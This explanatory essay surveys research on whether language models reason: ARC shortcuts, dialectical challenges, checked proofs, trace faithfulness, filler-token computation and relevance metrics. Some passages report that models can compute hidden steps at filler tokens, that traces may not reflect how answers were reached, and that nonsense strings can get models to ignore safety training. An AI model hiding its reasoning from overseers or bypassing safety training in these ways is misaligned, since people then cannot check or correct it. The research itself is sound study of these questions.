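People, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73% of the grids right, and about 7% of their right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. So o3 matched people on accuracy but relied on unintended rules far more often. When the models were given images, accuracy instead understated how often they found the intended rule, since all three stated it more often than they drew the correct grid.

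The human figure is less certain than it looks, because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with their right answers. If all of those were poor rules, the human share would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the 20-point gap depends partly on how many of them were poor. People also never saw the color numbers that led the models to take shortcuts, and Beger and colleagues accept that people might do the same if they had to work from text. They are challenging the assumption that a high score on the text version shows humanlike abstraction, and their results do undermine it for these 2025 models.

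The 27% suggests how many right answers might become wrong if the colors were renumbered. It is not the share of answers that o3 gave without reasoning, because a model that finds "second smallest among the rarest" has worked from the puzzle, even though it has mistaken an accidental feature for a relevant one. The figure also relies on the models' own statements of their rules. The stated rule agreed with the grid in over 90% of the cases that the researchers examined, but a model could have settled on the grid first and then found a rule to match.

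More test grids per puzzle make it harder for a rule that works only by coincidence to pass. Mondorf and colleagues used ten, where ConceptARC has three, and every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B got 63.5% of the grids right. If it had fully grasped 63.5% of the puzzles and failed the others completely, it would have got all ten right on 63.5% of them. If instead it had an independent 63.5% chance on each grid, it would have done so on about 1%, since 0.635¹⁰ ≈ 0.01. The actual result is in between. Some of the failures may come from rules that work on most grids, and some from slips in applying a correct rule.

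### Arguing with a right answer

Another approach keeps the question the same and challenges the answer. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (Abbasloo, 2025) presents SIEV, a procedure from Microsoft Research based on the thesis, antithesis and synthesis of philosophical dialectics. A model answers a question and explains its answer (the thesis). A second copy of the model writes an opposing response (the antithesis). The first copy then reads the objection and gives a final answer (the synthesis).

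Abbasloo tested 21 models this way on two standard tests where top models were already close to the maximum score: GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. On the math problems, OpenAI's GPT-5-chat and o3 were right 96.4% and 97.1% of the time at first, so an ordinary test would rate them about equally. After the objection, GPT-5-chat fell to 56.2% and o3 to 93.6%.

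A second score, the dialectic score, rewards models that produce real opposition:

DS = p_S × (λ + (1 − λ) × p_OC^γ)

Here p_S is accuracy after the objection and p_OC is the share of questions on which the objection gave a different answer from the original. Abbasloo set λ to 0.7 and γ to 1. The correction moves o3-mini, for example, from second place to seventh. The model kept 91.6% accuracy, but the objection gave a different answer on only 29.4% of the questions, so its dialectic score is 91.6 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.294) ≈ 72.

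Large losses may simply show that a model defers to criticism, though Abbasloo interprets them as a sign of fragile reasoning or the replay of familiar patterns. The prompts tell the second copy to attack the answer "EVEN if you think the answer is already correct", then ask the first copy to "update your answer" in response. A model that tended to defer would lose points even if it had worked the problem out, while a model that stuck to a memorized answer would keep them. GPT-5 also gained between 5.4 and 14 points when a different model wrote the objection. That change shouldn't have made so much difference if the score mainly reflected how GPT-5 had reached its first answer.

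SIEV is more useful as a measure of how well correct answers hold up when challenged than as a measure of reasoning, and that matters to people who argue with chatbots. It would measure reasoning better if the score rewarded models for telling good objections from bad ones. Abbasloo describes a case where GPT-5 answered a physics question incorrectly, read an objection that contained the right answer, and kept its own. A model that worked from the physics should have accepted that objection and rejected a bad one. Abbasloo acknowledges that the scores don't certify genuine reasoning.

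### Marking the whole proof

In mathematics, graders can mark every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Suppose a question asks for the largest number of regions you can make inside a circle by placing points on it and joining every pair with a straight line. For one to five points the answers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so a solver who guesses that the number doubles each time will be right. For six points the answer is 31. The solver would get full marks on a test that checks only final answers and stops at five points, but a grader who asked for a proof would find no argument for doubling.

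The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, requires full proofs of new problems, so a high score is stronger evidence of reasoning than correct numerical answers. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. According to Lean's published timeline, the AI system Aristotle reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 and ByteDance's Seed Prover reached silver, both using Lean. Quanta Magazine notes that general reasoning models were also winning gold medals at the Olympiad.

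A correct proof is good evidence of reasoning because errors accumulate. A system that wrote plausible steps without keeping track of the logic, and got each step right 90% of the time by luck and familiarity, would complete a 30-step proof correctly about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04) and a 1,000-step proof essentially never. The 90% is invented, and real errors aren't independent, but any fixed rate below 100% makes a correct proof very unlikely if the proof is long enough.

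This argument is weaker when a program checks the proof. If the program can recognize a correct 30-step proof, the careless system will almost certainly produce one within 100 attempts. If the program checks each step as the system writes it, even a 1,000-step proof takes only about 1,100 attempts at individual steps. What a computer-checked proof shows about a model therefore depends on what the checker contributed. A checker rejects invalid steps but doesn't choose among the valid ones, nearly all of which lead nowhere useful. If a proof involves 100 decisions with ten valid options at each, and only one option leads on to the theorem, there are 10¹⁰⁰ paths. Checking validity can't distinguish the right path from the others until the end, so something other than the checker has to guide the choices.

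### Two problems that nobody had solved

The unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart on a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a rescaled grid gives *n*^(1 + C/log log *n*) pairs, where C is a constant. This grows only slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that nothing could do substantially better, and for decades most mathematicians agreed. OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The proof constructs, for infinitely many values of *n*, arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, later showed that δ can be 0.014. Even a δ this small eventually exceeds C/log log *n*, which shrinks toward zero as *n* grows.

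A group of outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose one, with no special training in mathematics and no added system for searching through proof strategies. OpenAI had given it a collection of Erdős problems, so this was one success among a number of tries. The number of tries doesn't matter here, because luck couldn't produce such a proof in even a few thousand attempts.

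The model can't have recalled the whole solution either, at least not from any known source, because the experts' literature supported the opposite conclusion. But it did know the methods the proof uses, infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory. These were familiar to specialists in algebraic number theory, and the surprise was that they had consequences for points in a plane. A commentary from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) plays the achievement down a little for this reason. It credits the model with assuming that Erdős was wrong and persisting in applying known approaches until one worked, though it adds that a graduate student who had done so would be a celebrity. This is compatible with Kambhampati's suspicion of approximate retrieval if "retrieval" includes taking tools from one field and fitting them correctly to a problem in another. By the standard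 of relevance-driven reasoning, the fitting is the important part, because each tool works only if the problem meets its conditions.

The Riemann hypothesis is the more famous and more complicated case. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, all lie on one line in the complex plane, except for a known set at the negative even integers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof developed with an internal version of Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean.

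The Lean community certified the proof the next day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), four things had to hold:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis has to be right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code has to compile without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
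3. The code has to prove that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared the two and found that they matched.
4. The proof has to be valid. Lean's own checker and several independent ones accepted it, including two that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

This is about as thorough as a check of correctness gets, and it required nobody to understand the argument.

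It is harder to tell how much of the proof came from Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of work in which Alpöge directed the search and Claude developed the arguments, with Claude's share growing toward the end. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI couldn't have done it alone and that the result depended on extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Marcus is right that this makes the proof weaker evidence about Claude than an unaided proof would have been. But Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of the argument, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Claude made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics, so those parts can't have come from him.

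Lean must have helped too, since it is hard to imagine anyone producing 17 million lines that compile without running the checker along the way. So we can't infer much from the proof about how often Claude's individual steps were right the first time. But the strategy came from Alpöge and Claude together, since the checker couldn't have supplied it.

The lack of an earlier complete proof is better evidence against recall than the length of the code. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working without AI on a separate proof, but his draft appeared only on the day of Alpöge's announcement and still has gaps. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* estimates that the code is longer than all the Lean that people have ever written, but length is a poor measure of content. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked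 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original.

Comments by Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford give some evidence about how new the ideas were. In October 2026 an OpenAI model had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Keating says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) that this earlier proof combined many things people "had toyed with", while the new one looks quite different at first glance. The new proof is 17 million lines long, so this first impression deserves some caution.

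If companies try their models on hundreds of open problems and announce only the successes, those may be the problems that happened to suit a machine. The Riemann hypothesis is hard to dismiss in this way because people had named it in advance as the test to watch, as Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in a passage quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The proof is still a result in mathematics, where a program can check the work, and it is weaker evidence about how models answer questions in law or medicine.

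### The proof and the route to it

For both problems, then, it is very unlikely that the correct answer came from recalling a finished solution, guessing, or following a rule that happened to work. The check would have rejected a proof of some other statement, so the output had to depend on what the problem asked. The likelihood ratio very strongly favors reasoning, as long as the system doing the reasoning can include a checker and, in the Riemann case, a mathematician.

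A valid proof gives reasons to believe the theorem, but they need not be the reasons that led the model to it. The 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof establishes the theorem as well as the 17-million-line version does, so a reader can't tell from validity alone which steps mattered in the search. The same is true of proofs by human mathematicians, who rarely publish their false starts.

Companies have released some accounts of the search, but each has been edited. OpenAI published an abridged version of the chain of thought behind the unit distance proof. The Riemann proof has a timeline covering October 6 to November 16, which Alpöge says Claude compiled, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026). The fullest account is Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, a volume on two of the research runs behind an earlier result. In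 that result, from August 2026, Claude increased the share of the zeta function's zeros known to obey the Riemann hypothesis. According to a note at the front of the volume, Claude rewrote the story from the runs' logs to make it readable, no human wrote or edited any of the text, and nobody has independently verified the mathematics in it. Mathematicians examined the August result, and a Lean version passed a standard check, but the history of how Claude reached it has had no comparable test.

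## What a coherent explanation shows

A written solution is coherent if each step follows from what came before and the steps together lead to the answer. Readers can check coherence by reading the solution, but it is weak evidence that the model took those steps. In the pencil problem, a model that recalled 138 can write the same working as one that computed it. If both write coherent solutions nearly every time, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

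### Guessing which sentence mattered

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people who read a trace correctly judge which steps led to which. They used 30 traces that two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written for 15 grade-school math problems. To find the real dependencies, they deleted one sentence from a trace and had the model regenerate a later one. The model always picked its most probable token, so any change had to come from the deletion. Another language model then rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers counted the later sentence as dependent on the deleted one if the rating was 2 or less and as independent if it was 8 or more, and ignored the cases in between.

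They then gave 50 questions to each of 80 people with university degrees. For each question, readers saw a trace up to a target sentence, along with what the target would change into, and had to pick which of four marked earlier sentences would cause that change if removed. They were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and neither did a technical education or experience with AI. On the 25 questions where at least half of the readers agreed, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time.

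Readers' average score combines 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces with 20.9% on Qwen's, and the Qwen score is worse than guessing. Their intuitions about Qwen's text may have misled them, but there were only about 25 questions per model.

In one of the problems, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting the earlier sentence that mentions the 60 meters made no difference, though a reader might well choose it as the important one. Presumably the model could still find the number in the question. The important sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Without it, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find".

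This example also shows that deleting a sentence has limits as a test. It shows what led the model to write a later sentence, which depends partly on the order of topics, and it misses the influence of any information that the model can find in two places. The researchers also had to exclude the sentence just before the target, often the one a reader would expect to matter most, because a model that loses its last sentence tends to write it again. The study is good evidence that people can't tell from reading which sentences influenced the text, but weaker evidence that the arithmetic in a trace does nothing. Researchers test the arithmetic's effect more directly by editing a trace and checking whether the final answer changes.

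### Traces from the wrong maze

A trace may not even have to be about the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, studied this with mazes, because a program can check every step of a maze search, while traces in ordinary language are open to interpretation. Each maze was a 30 × 30 grid with walls, a start and a goal. A standard algorithm called A* solves such mazes by repeatedly exploring the cell with the lowest value of

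f = g + h

where g is the distance from the start and h is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. The researchers had the algorithm print each operation as a short code, and these codes made up the trace.

They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes each. Some models saw each maze with its A* trace and the correct path. For others, the researchers shuffled the traces, so each maze came with a correct A* trace from a different maze, followed by the correct path for the original maze. The table gives the share of 1,000 test mazes for which each model found a valid path.

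| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Same kind | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| No loops | Caves dug by a random walk | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Same kind | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Caves dug by a random walk | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were solving, yet they usually did better than the others. The traces still helped, since a model trained on loop-free mazes and paths without traces solved only 10.0%. Writing long, regular text before the answer evidently improved it, whatever the text was about.

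For the models trained on correct traces, valid traces and correct paths usually occurred together on familiar mazes. On the loop-free ones, 97.7% of the correct paths came with a completely valid trace, even though a single illegal operation makes a whole trace invalid. This link was weaker on harder mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 mazes with A* traces of up to 3,500 tokens. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, only 51.8% of its correct paths came with a valid trace.

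Reinforcement learning could weaken the link too. The researchers took the model trained on random-wall mazes with correct traces and rewarded it only for correct paths. Its accuracy on those mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The loop-free model kept producing valid traces under the same training, so this training doesn't always cause the decline.

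### Dots in place of words

Irrelevant text might help because every extra token gives the model another position at which to calculate. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested the extreme case, a row of dots before the answer. They trained a model with 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero when you add each digit position separately and keep only the last digit of each sum. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, and so do the second digits.

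On lists of 12 numbers, models that had to answer immediately were right 66% of the time, and models that wrote dots first were right 100%. On a related puzzle about pairs of numbers, models scored 78.7% with no intermediate text, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps.

The models learned to use the dots only with special training data. Half of their examples had to contain written steps that could be done in any order, such as a list of the sums of all pairs. Models trained on dots alone did no better than those that answered immediately, and training on steps that built on one another didn't help either. Commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from dots on standard tests, so in 2024 it was reasonable to think the result was possible in principle but didn't affect real systems.

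Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, now benefit without special training from filler placed between the question and the answer. The filler was dots, counting sequences or the alphabet, and the prompt included five examples in the same format. On systems of equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. DeepSeek V3 also went from 54% to 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" But it improved by only three points when it had to add two facts, and another large model, Qwen 3 480B, didn't improve on addition at all.

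Brauer and colleagues also recovered many of the intermediate values from the models' internal activity at the filler positions. This means a model can work through relevant steps while giving no explanation, so the lack of a sensible explanation is poor evidence that it didn't reason.

Dots can't always replace words. They give the model room for calculations that can run in parallel, but not for long sequences in which each calculation needs the result of the last, such as working out the order of a deck of cards after many shuffles. For those, the model still has to write down intermediate results in some form. *State over Tokens* (Levy et al.) calls the sequence that the model uses "reasoning tokens" and the same sequence as an English reader understands it "reasoning text."

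### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati's group, which ran the maze experiments, thinks of traces as prompts that models write for themselves. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, express the idea as an inequality:

P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

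T is the task, PA is some added text (a "prompt augmentation"), and Sol means that the model's output solves the task. The inequality means that the model is more likely to succeed with the added text than without it. The researchers speculate that training teaches a model to find a useful PA for each task, perhaps one that makes the problem more like those in its training data. The text would not have to make sense to a person. The researchers point out that nonsense strings can also get models to ignore their safety training.

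Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the trace from such a prompt might fill the model's context with text that makes it easier to "approximately retrieve" something that looks like a solution. He compared this to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter, although related ones may help.

The hypothesis explains why irrelevant text can be useful, but it doesn't easily explain the group's own maze results. A randomly generated 30 × 30 maze almost certainly isn't in the training data, so the model has no stored path to retrieve, and similar mazes can have quite different solutions. Yet the models trained on swapped traces found valid paths for more than 80% of new mazes of the kind they had trained on, which fits hidden calculation better. Retrieval could still explain the result if the model retrieves a method and applies it to each maze, but that would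 be relevance-driven reasoning as defined here.

Kambhampati and colleagues make a separate, more convincing argument that users shouldn't rely on traces, because even when a trace means what it appears to mean, the match may be accidental. In an experiment by members of the group, people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept it, right or wrong, when they saw a trace or a summary of one. The group therefore recommends checking the solution itself.

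### From toy models to large ones

These experiments show that an irrelevant trace can help a model reach the right answer, but not how often this happens in the models people use. The maze models had to imitate whatever traces the researchers gave them, even nonsensical ones. Large models first learn from ordinary text, in which words usually bear on what follows, and reinforcement learning then favors whichever traces help.

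In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke raises similar objections to a different Arizona State paper, which used a model of about 600,000 parameters to apply fixed operations to strings of letters. Goedecke argues that such a model is too small to reason, and that following a set procedure is only computation. Reasoning, in this view, means choosing between approaches and changing direction, as large models do with words like "wait". The size objection also applies to the maze models, which are over a thousand times smaller than DeepSeek V3. The procedure objection applies less well, since an A* search involves choosing among routes and abandoning poor ones.

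Researchers on both sides of the debate told Quanta Magazine that negative findings, especially about small open models, may not carry over to the latest commercial ones. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that some well-known failures that Apple researchers reported in 2025 came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

Some experiments have used larger models already trained on ordinary text. Valmeekam and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 further on the mazes and got broadly similar results. Kambhampati and colleagues also report a question-answering experiment with Llama and Qwen models, in which wrong traces paired with right answers worked better as training material than right traces did.

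*Shape of Thought* (2025) offers a less radical explanation for such results. Models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters improved after training on traces from stronger models, even though every trace ended in a wrong answer. The researchers suggest that the traces resembled text the smaller models would write themselves, and that many contained mostly valid steps, which the models could have learned from. Learning from valid steps can't explain the swapped mazes, where the whole trace was about something else.

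Small models can also learn to reason. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), researchers trained small transformers on puzzles about chains of 12 items, using only puzzles that needed at most four steps. The models then solved every test puzzle, including ones that needed up to 11 steps, with an efficient algorithm that follows the chain. Results from small models therefore don't support a general claim that reasoning traces play no part in producing answers.

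### Automatic judges of coherence

Companies and researchers often use language models to grade traces, because there are far too many for people to read. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) measured how well this works by planting errors in 450 solutions to competition math problems. Human markers had approved every step of the original solutions. In each one, Mittal and Arike replaced a step near the middle with a plausible rewrite that didn't follow from the previous steps, such as one that swapped "add" for "subtract". Three models from 2025 then judged a single step in its context, or looked for an error in the whole solution.

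| Judge | Flags a bad step | Flags a good step | Flags a solution with an error | Flags a solution without one | Finds the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

The judges caught most errors but also raised many false alarms. When o4-mini flags a whole solution, the likelihood ratio in favor of an error is only 94.2 / 40.4 ≈ 2.3. When it finds nothing wrong, the ratio in favor of a sound solution is 59.6 / 5.8 ≈ 10, so its approval is stronger evidence than its objections. This ratio would be lower for subtler errors. The judge also did better on steps full of mathematical symbols than on steps in plain words, which suggests it would do worse on legal or medical arguments.

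The judges were poor at noticing gaps. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to score completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% missing, the judges still gave averages of 2.9 to 3.3, compared with a reference average of 2.2 from GPT-4.1 when it could see which steps were gone. The judges seem to have mistaken smooth text for complete text. Newer models may do better at all of this.

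Other tools try to predict from a trace whether its answer is wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) asked whether these detectors respond to the reasoning or only to the final answer. In one test, FORCE, they replaced the final answer in every response with the correct one, and in the other, REMOVE, they deleted the lines that announce the answer. Both tests leave the reasoning unchanged, so a detector that responds to the reasoning should do about equally well in both. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random wrong response as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 50%.

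RACE, a detector meant to assess reasoning as well as answers, scored 76% under FORCE and 55% under REMOVE on puzzles about tracking objects that change hands. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 24% under FORCE, where it rated the right responses as more suspicious, and 59% under REMOVE. These results are for Gemma-3-27B, but the scores varied a lot on other models too.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also built their own detector, TRACT, which compares ten traces for the same question on features such as question marks, hedging words, sentence lengths and shared vocabulary. It does not follow the arguments in the traces. Its scores ranged from 45% to 84% and were often the best. They hardly changed between the two tests, mostly because TRACT discards the answer lines before it starts. These results show that the style of a trace carries some information about whether the answer is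 right. They also show that a detector can pass both tests without checking any logic, as the researchers acknowledge.

Even a perfect test of coherence would not show whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Mittal and Arike call a solution "causally unfaithful" if a step doesn't follow, but their benchmark measures the logic of the text, not the process that produced it.

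### When fitting together is hard

Coherence is strong evidence when it is hard to achieve by accident. Suppose someone decodes a 100-letter message in which each letter of the alphabet stands for another. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys. English spelling is predictable enough that each extra letter rules out roughly eight in nine of the wrong keys that still give readable text. On average, less than one wrong key should be left after 28 letters, and about 10⁻⁶⁹ after 100. If the whole message reads as sensible English, the key is right, whatever the decoder says about how they found it.

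This works because the decoder didn't choose the message and has to apply the same key to every letter. Someone who could change the key for each word could decode the text into almost any message. Most prose explanations are closer to this second case, because the writer can choose each sentence to fit the ones before it.

How much a coherent explanation counts as evidence therefore depends on how many independent facts it has to fit and how freely the writer could adjust it to fit them. A diagnosis that accounts for eight separate test results has more support than one that smoothly explains a single symptom. But the eight results support the diagnosis less if the model saw them all first and could pick from hundreds of diseases.

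The maze answers are strong evidence by this standard. A valid path has to avoid every wall in a particular maze and end at the goal, so a model that found such a path almost certainly worked from that maze, even if its trace described a different maze.

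## Relevance scores and tests that remove the question

Most written answers fit their questions much more loosely than a path fits its maze. Researchers have tried to measure how well answers fit, and have also removed the question to see whether the model still answers correctly.

### Scoring relevance

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice argued that people expect cooperative speakers to follow several maxims, including the maxim of relation, "Be relevant". Listeners rely on this maxim to infer what a speaker leaves unsaid. If a driver says they are out of petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner, the driver infers that the garage is probably open and sells petrol. Because listeners fill in the connection themselves, they judge relevance generously, and a reader who trusts a chatbot will often find some way to connect its reply to the question.

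Developers use software to score relevance when there are too many replies to read. Ragas, a toolkit for testing systems that answer questions from a set of documents, works backward from the answer. As *REANIMATOR* (2025) describes the method, a language model reads the answer and writes several questions that it could be answering. A second model converts each of these questions, and the real one, into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that points in a similar direction for texts with similar meanings. The score is the average similarity, which *Venn Diagram Prompting* (2024) writes as

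Answer relevance = (1/N) × Σᵢ cos(E_gᵢ, E_o)

N is the number of generated questions, E_gᵢ is the embedding of the i-th one, and E_o is the embedding of the original question. The cosine is 1 if two embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

The pencil problem shows what this score misses. The similarities below are invented, but the pattern follows from the method.

| Answer | Similarity of three generated questions | Score |
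|---|---|---|
| "The school has 138 pencils left." (right) | 0.80, 0.76, 0.78 | 0.78 |
| "The school has 108 pencils left." (wrong) | 0.80, 0.76, 0.78 | 0.78 |
| "To find how many pencils are left, subtract the ones handed out from the total." (boilerplate) | 0.86, 0.84, 0.82 | 0.84 |

The right and wrong answers both lead to questions like "How many pencils does the school have left?", so they score the same. The boilerplate scores highest because it repeats more of the question, even though it would fit many other problems without answering any of them. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, also lists the lack of a correctness test as one of the score's limits.

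The scores are hard to interpret even as measures of relevance. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) reports that some generated questions were wrong or only trivially reworded, and that many embedding models give high similarities even to random pairs of sentences. A score of 0.78 therefore means little without an unrelated answer's score for comparison.

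The main problem is that nearly all answers are relevant, and better scoring wouldn't change that. In *ragR* (2026), people rated the answers to 30 questions in each of three experiments, and in two of them they gave every answer full marks for relevance. The software's averages were slightly lower, at 0.95 and 0.88. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that reasons gives relevant answers 99% of the time and one that only writes fluently does so 95% of the time. A relevant answer then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04, which is almost no evidence of reasoning. An irrelevant answer has a ratio of 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2, so relevance scores are more useful for catching failures than for confirming reasoning.

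### Answers that fit only one question

A stronger idea is *specificity*, which compares how probable the answer is given the question with how probable it is in general:

specificity = log p(answer | question) − log p(answer)

This is the *pointwise mutual information* of the question and the answer, the logarithm of their joint probability divided by the product of their separate probabilities. The two forms are equal because p(question, answer) = p(answer | question) × p(question), so p(question) cancels. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this derivation and credits the use of the measure to a 2016 paper by Jiwei Li and colleagues, who wanted chatbots to stop replying "I don't know" to so many different messages. It also explains that choosing the most probable text favors generic wording, and that subtracting the second term removes this advantage.

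These are invented probabilities for the pencil problem, with logarithms to base 2 so that the result is in bits:

| Answer | With the question | Without it | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "138 pencils are left." | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 18.9 bits |
| "108 pencils are left." | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 13.3 bits |
| "That depends on several factors." | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1 bit |

Boilerplate scores low on specificity, but the wrong answer still scores well, partly because it mentions pencils. A recalled answer would score as high as a calculated one, since a memorized solution is very specific to its question. So a high score is evidence that the answer depended on something in the question, but not that the model reasoned.

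The second term, p(answer), is hard to calculate because it covers every question that someone might have asked. A simple control approximates it by taking a hundred questions with their answers, pairing each answer with a different question from the set, and scoring the mismatched pairs too. If an answer scores 0.45 with its own question and 0.44 with the others, it fits none of them in particular. The mismatched pairs also provide a baseline for how similar random sentences look. The control is stricter if the swapped questions are similar to the originals. If a model gives "138 pencils are left" the same probability after the 15-box problem as after the 14-box one, its answer didn't depend on the number of boxes.

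Researchers have used both ideas recently, though seldom to study how the newest chatbots write their answers. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) averages specificity over many prompts and responses as one way to compare language models. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) trains a small decision program on top of existing language models and includes a version of the swap, pairing each exam question with the options of a different question. A system that relies on the question should then do no better than chance.

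Calculating specificity for a model's answers requires the model's probabilities, which companies rarely release in full for their strongest systems. *PromptNCE* (2026) tested whether a language model could estimate specificity for any pair of texts from prompts alone, and found that success depended strongly on the dataset. Even a good estimate would describe the two texts, not how the model used the question to write its answer.

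The most direct application is to multiple-choice tests. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder Than Questions*, score each option x by how far the question raises its probability, as a share of the largest possible rise:

NPSQ = (log P(x | Q, C) − log P(x | C)) / (−log P(x | C))

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.50 before it sees the question and 0.55 afterward, while option B goes from 0.10 to 0.40. Ordinary scoring picks A. NPSQ scores A at 0.14 and B at 0.60, so it picks B, whose probability the question raised more.

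Cho and colleagues also measured how often a model's preference between its top two options came more from the options than from the question. It did so 20–40% of the time when the model could see all the options in its prompt, and 50–60% of the time when it rated each option separately as a continuation of the question. In the second format, they replaced one wrong option with "Hello, everyone." Llama 3.1 8B chose it on 93% of the questions in HellaSwag, a test about finishing descriptions of everyday scenes, because the phrase is so common. Under NPSQ it chose such options less than 0.2% of the time. The 93% result is partly a fault in the scoring, since a chatbot that answers in its own words wouldn't reply "Hello, everyone." The study covered only older open models (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral), and larger ones generally depended less on the options.

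### Hiding the question

A *partial-input test* withholds part of the input to see whether the model still answers correctly. The method became well known in 2018 through work on natural language inference, where a system decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier that received only the hypothesis. It was right about 67% of the time on a leading dataset, compared with about a third for guessing. The people who wrote the examples had left clues, such as using "nobody" or "no" when they needed a contradiction.

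For multiple-choice tests, the equivalent is to show the model the options without the question. Nishant Balepur, Abhilasha Ravichander and Rachel Rudinger did this with language models in 2024. Ovcharov's *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports that in 11 of 12 cases the models beat the strategy of always giving the most common answer, and that the researchers found no evidence that memorization explained it.

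Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 newer models from six families, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (grade-school science, not the grid puzzles that share its initials), MMLU and Super GPQA (graduate subjects). Each model answered with and without the question, and with and without step-by-step reasoning. These are some of the scores without the question, where chance is 25%:

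| Model | Science, direct answer | Science, with reasoning | MMLU, direct answer | MMLU, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
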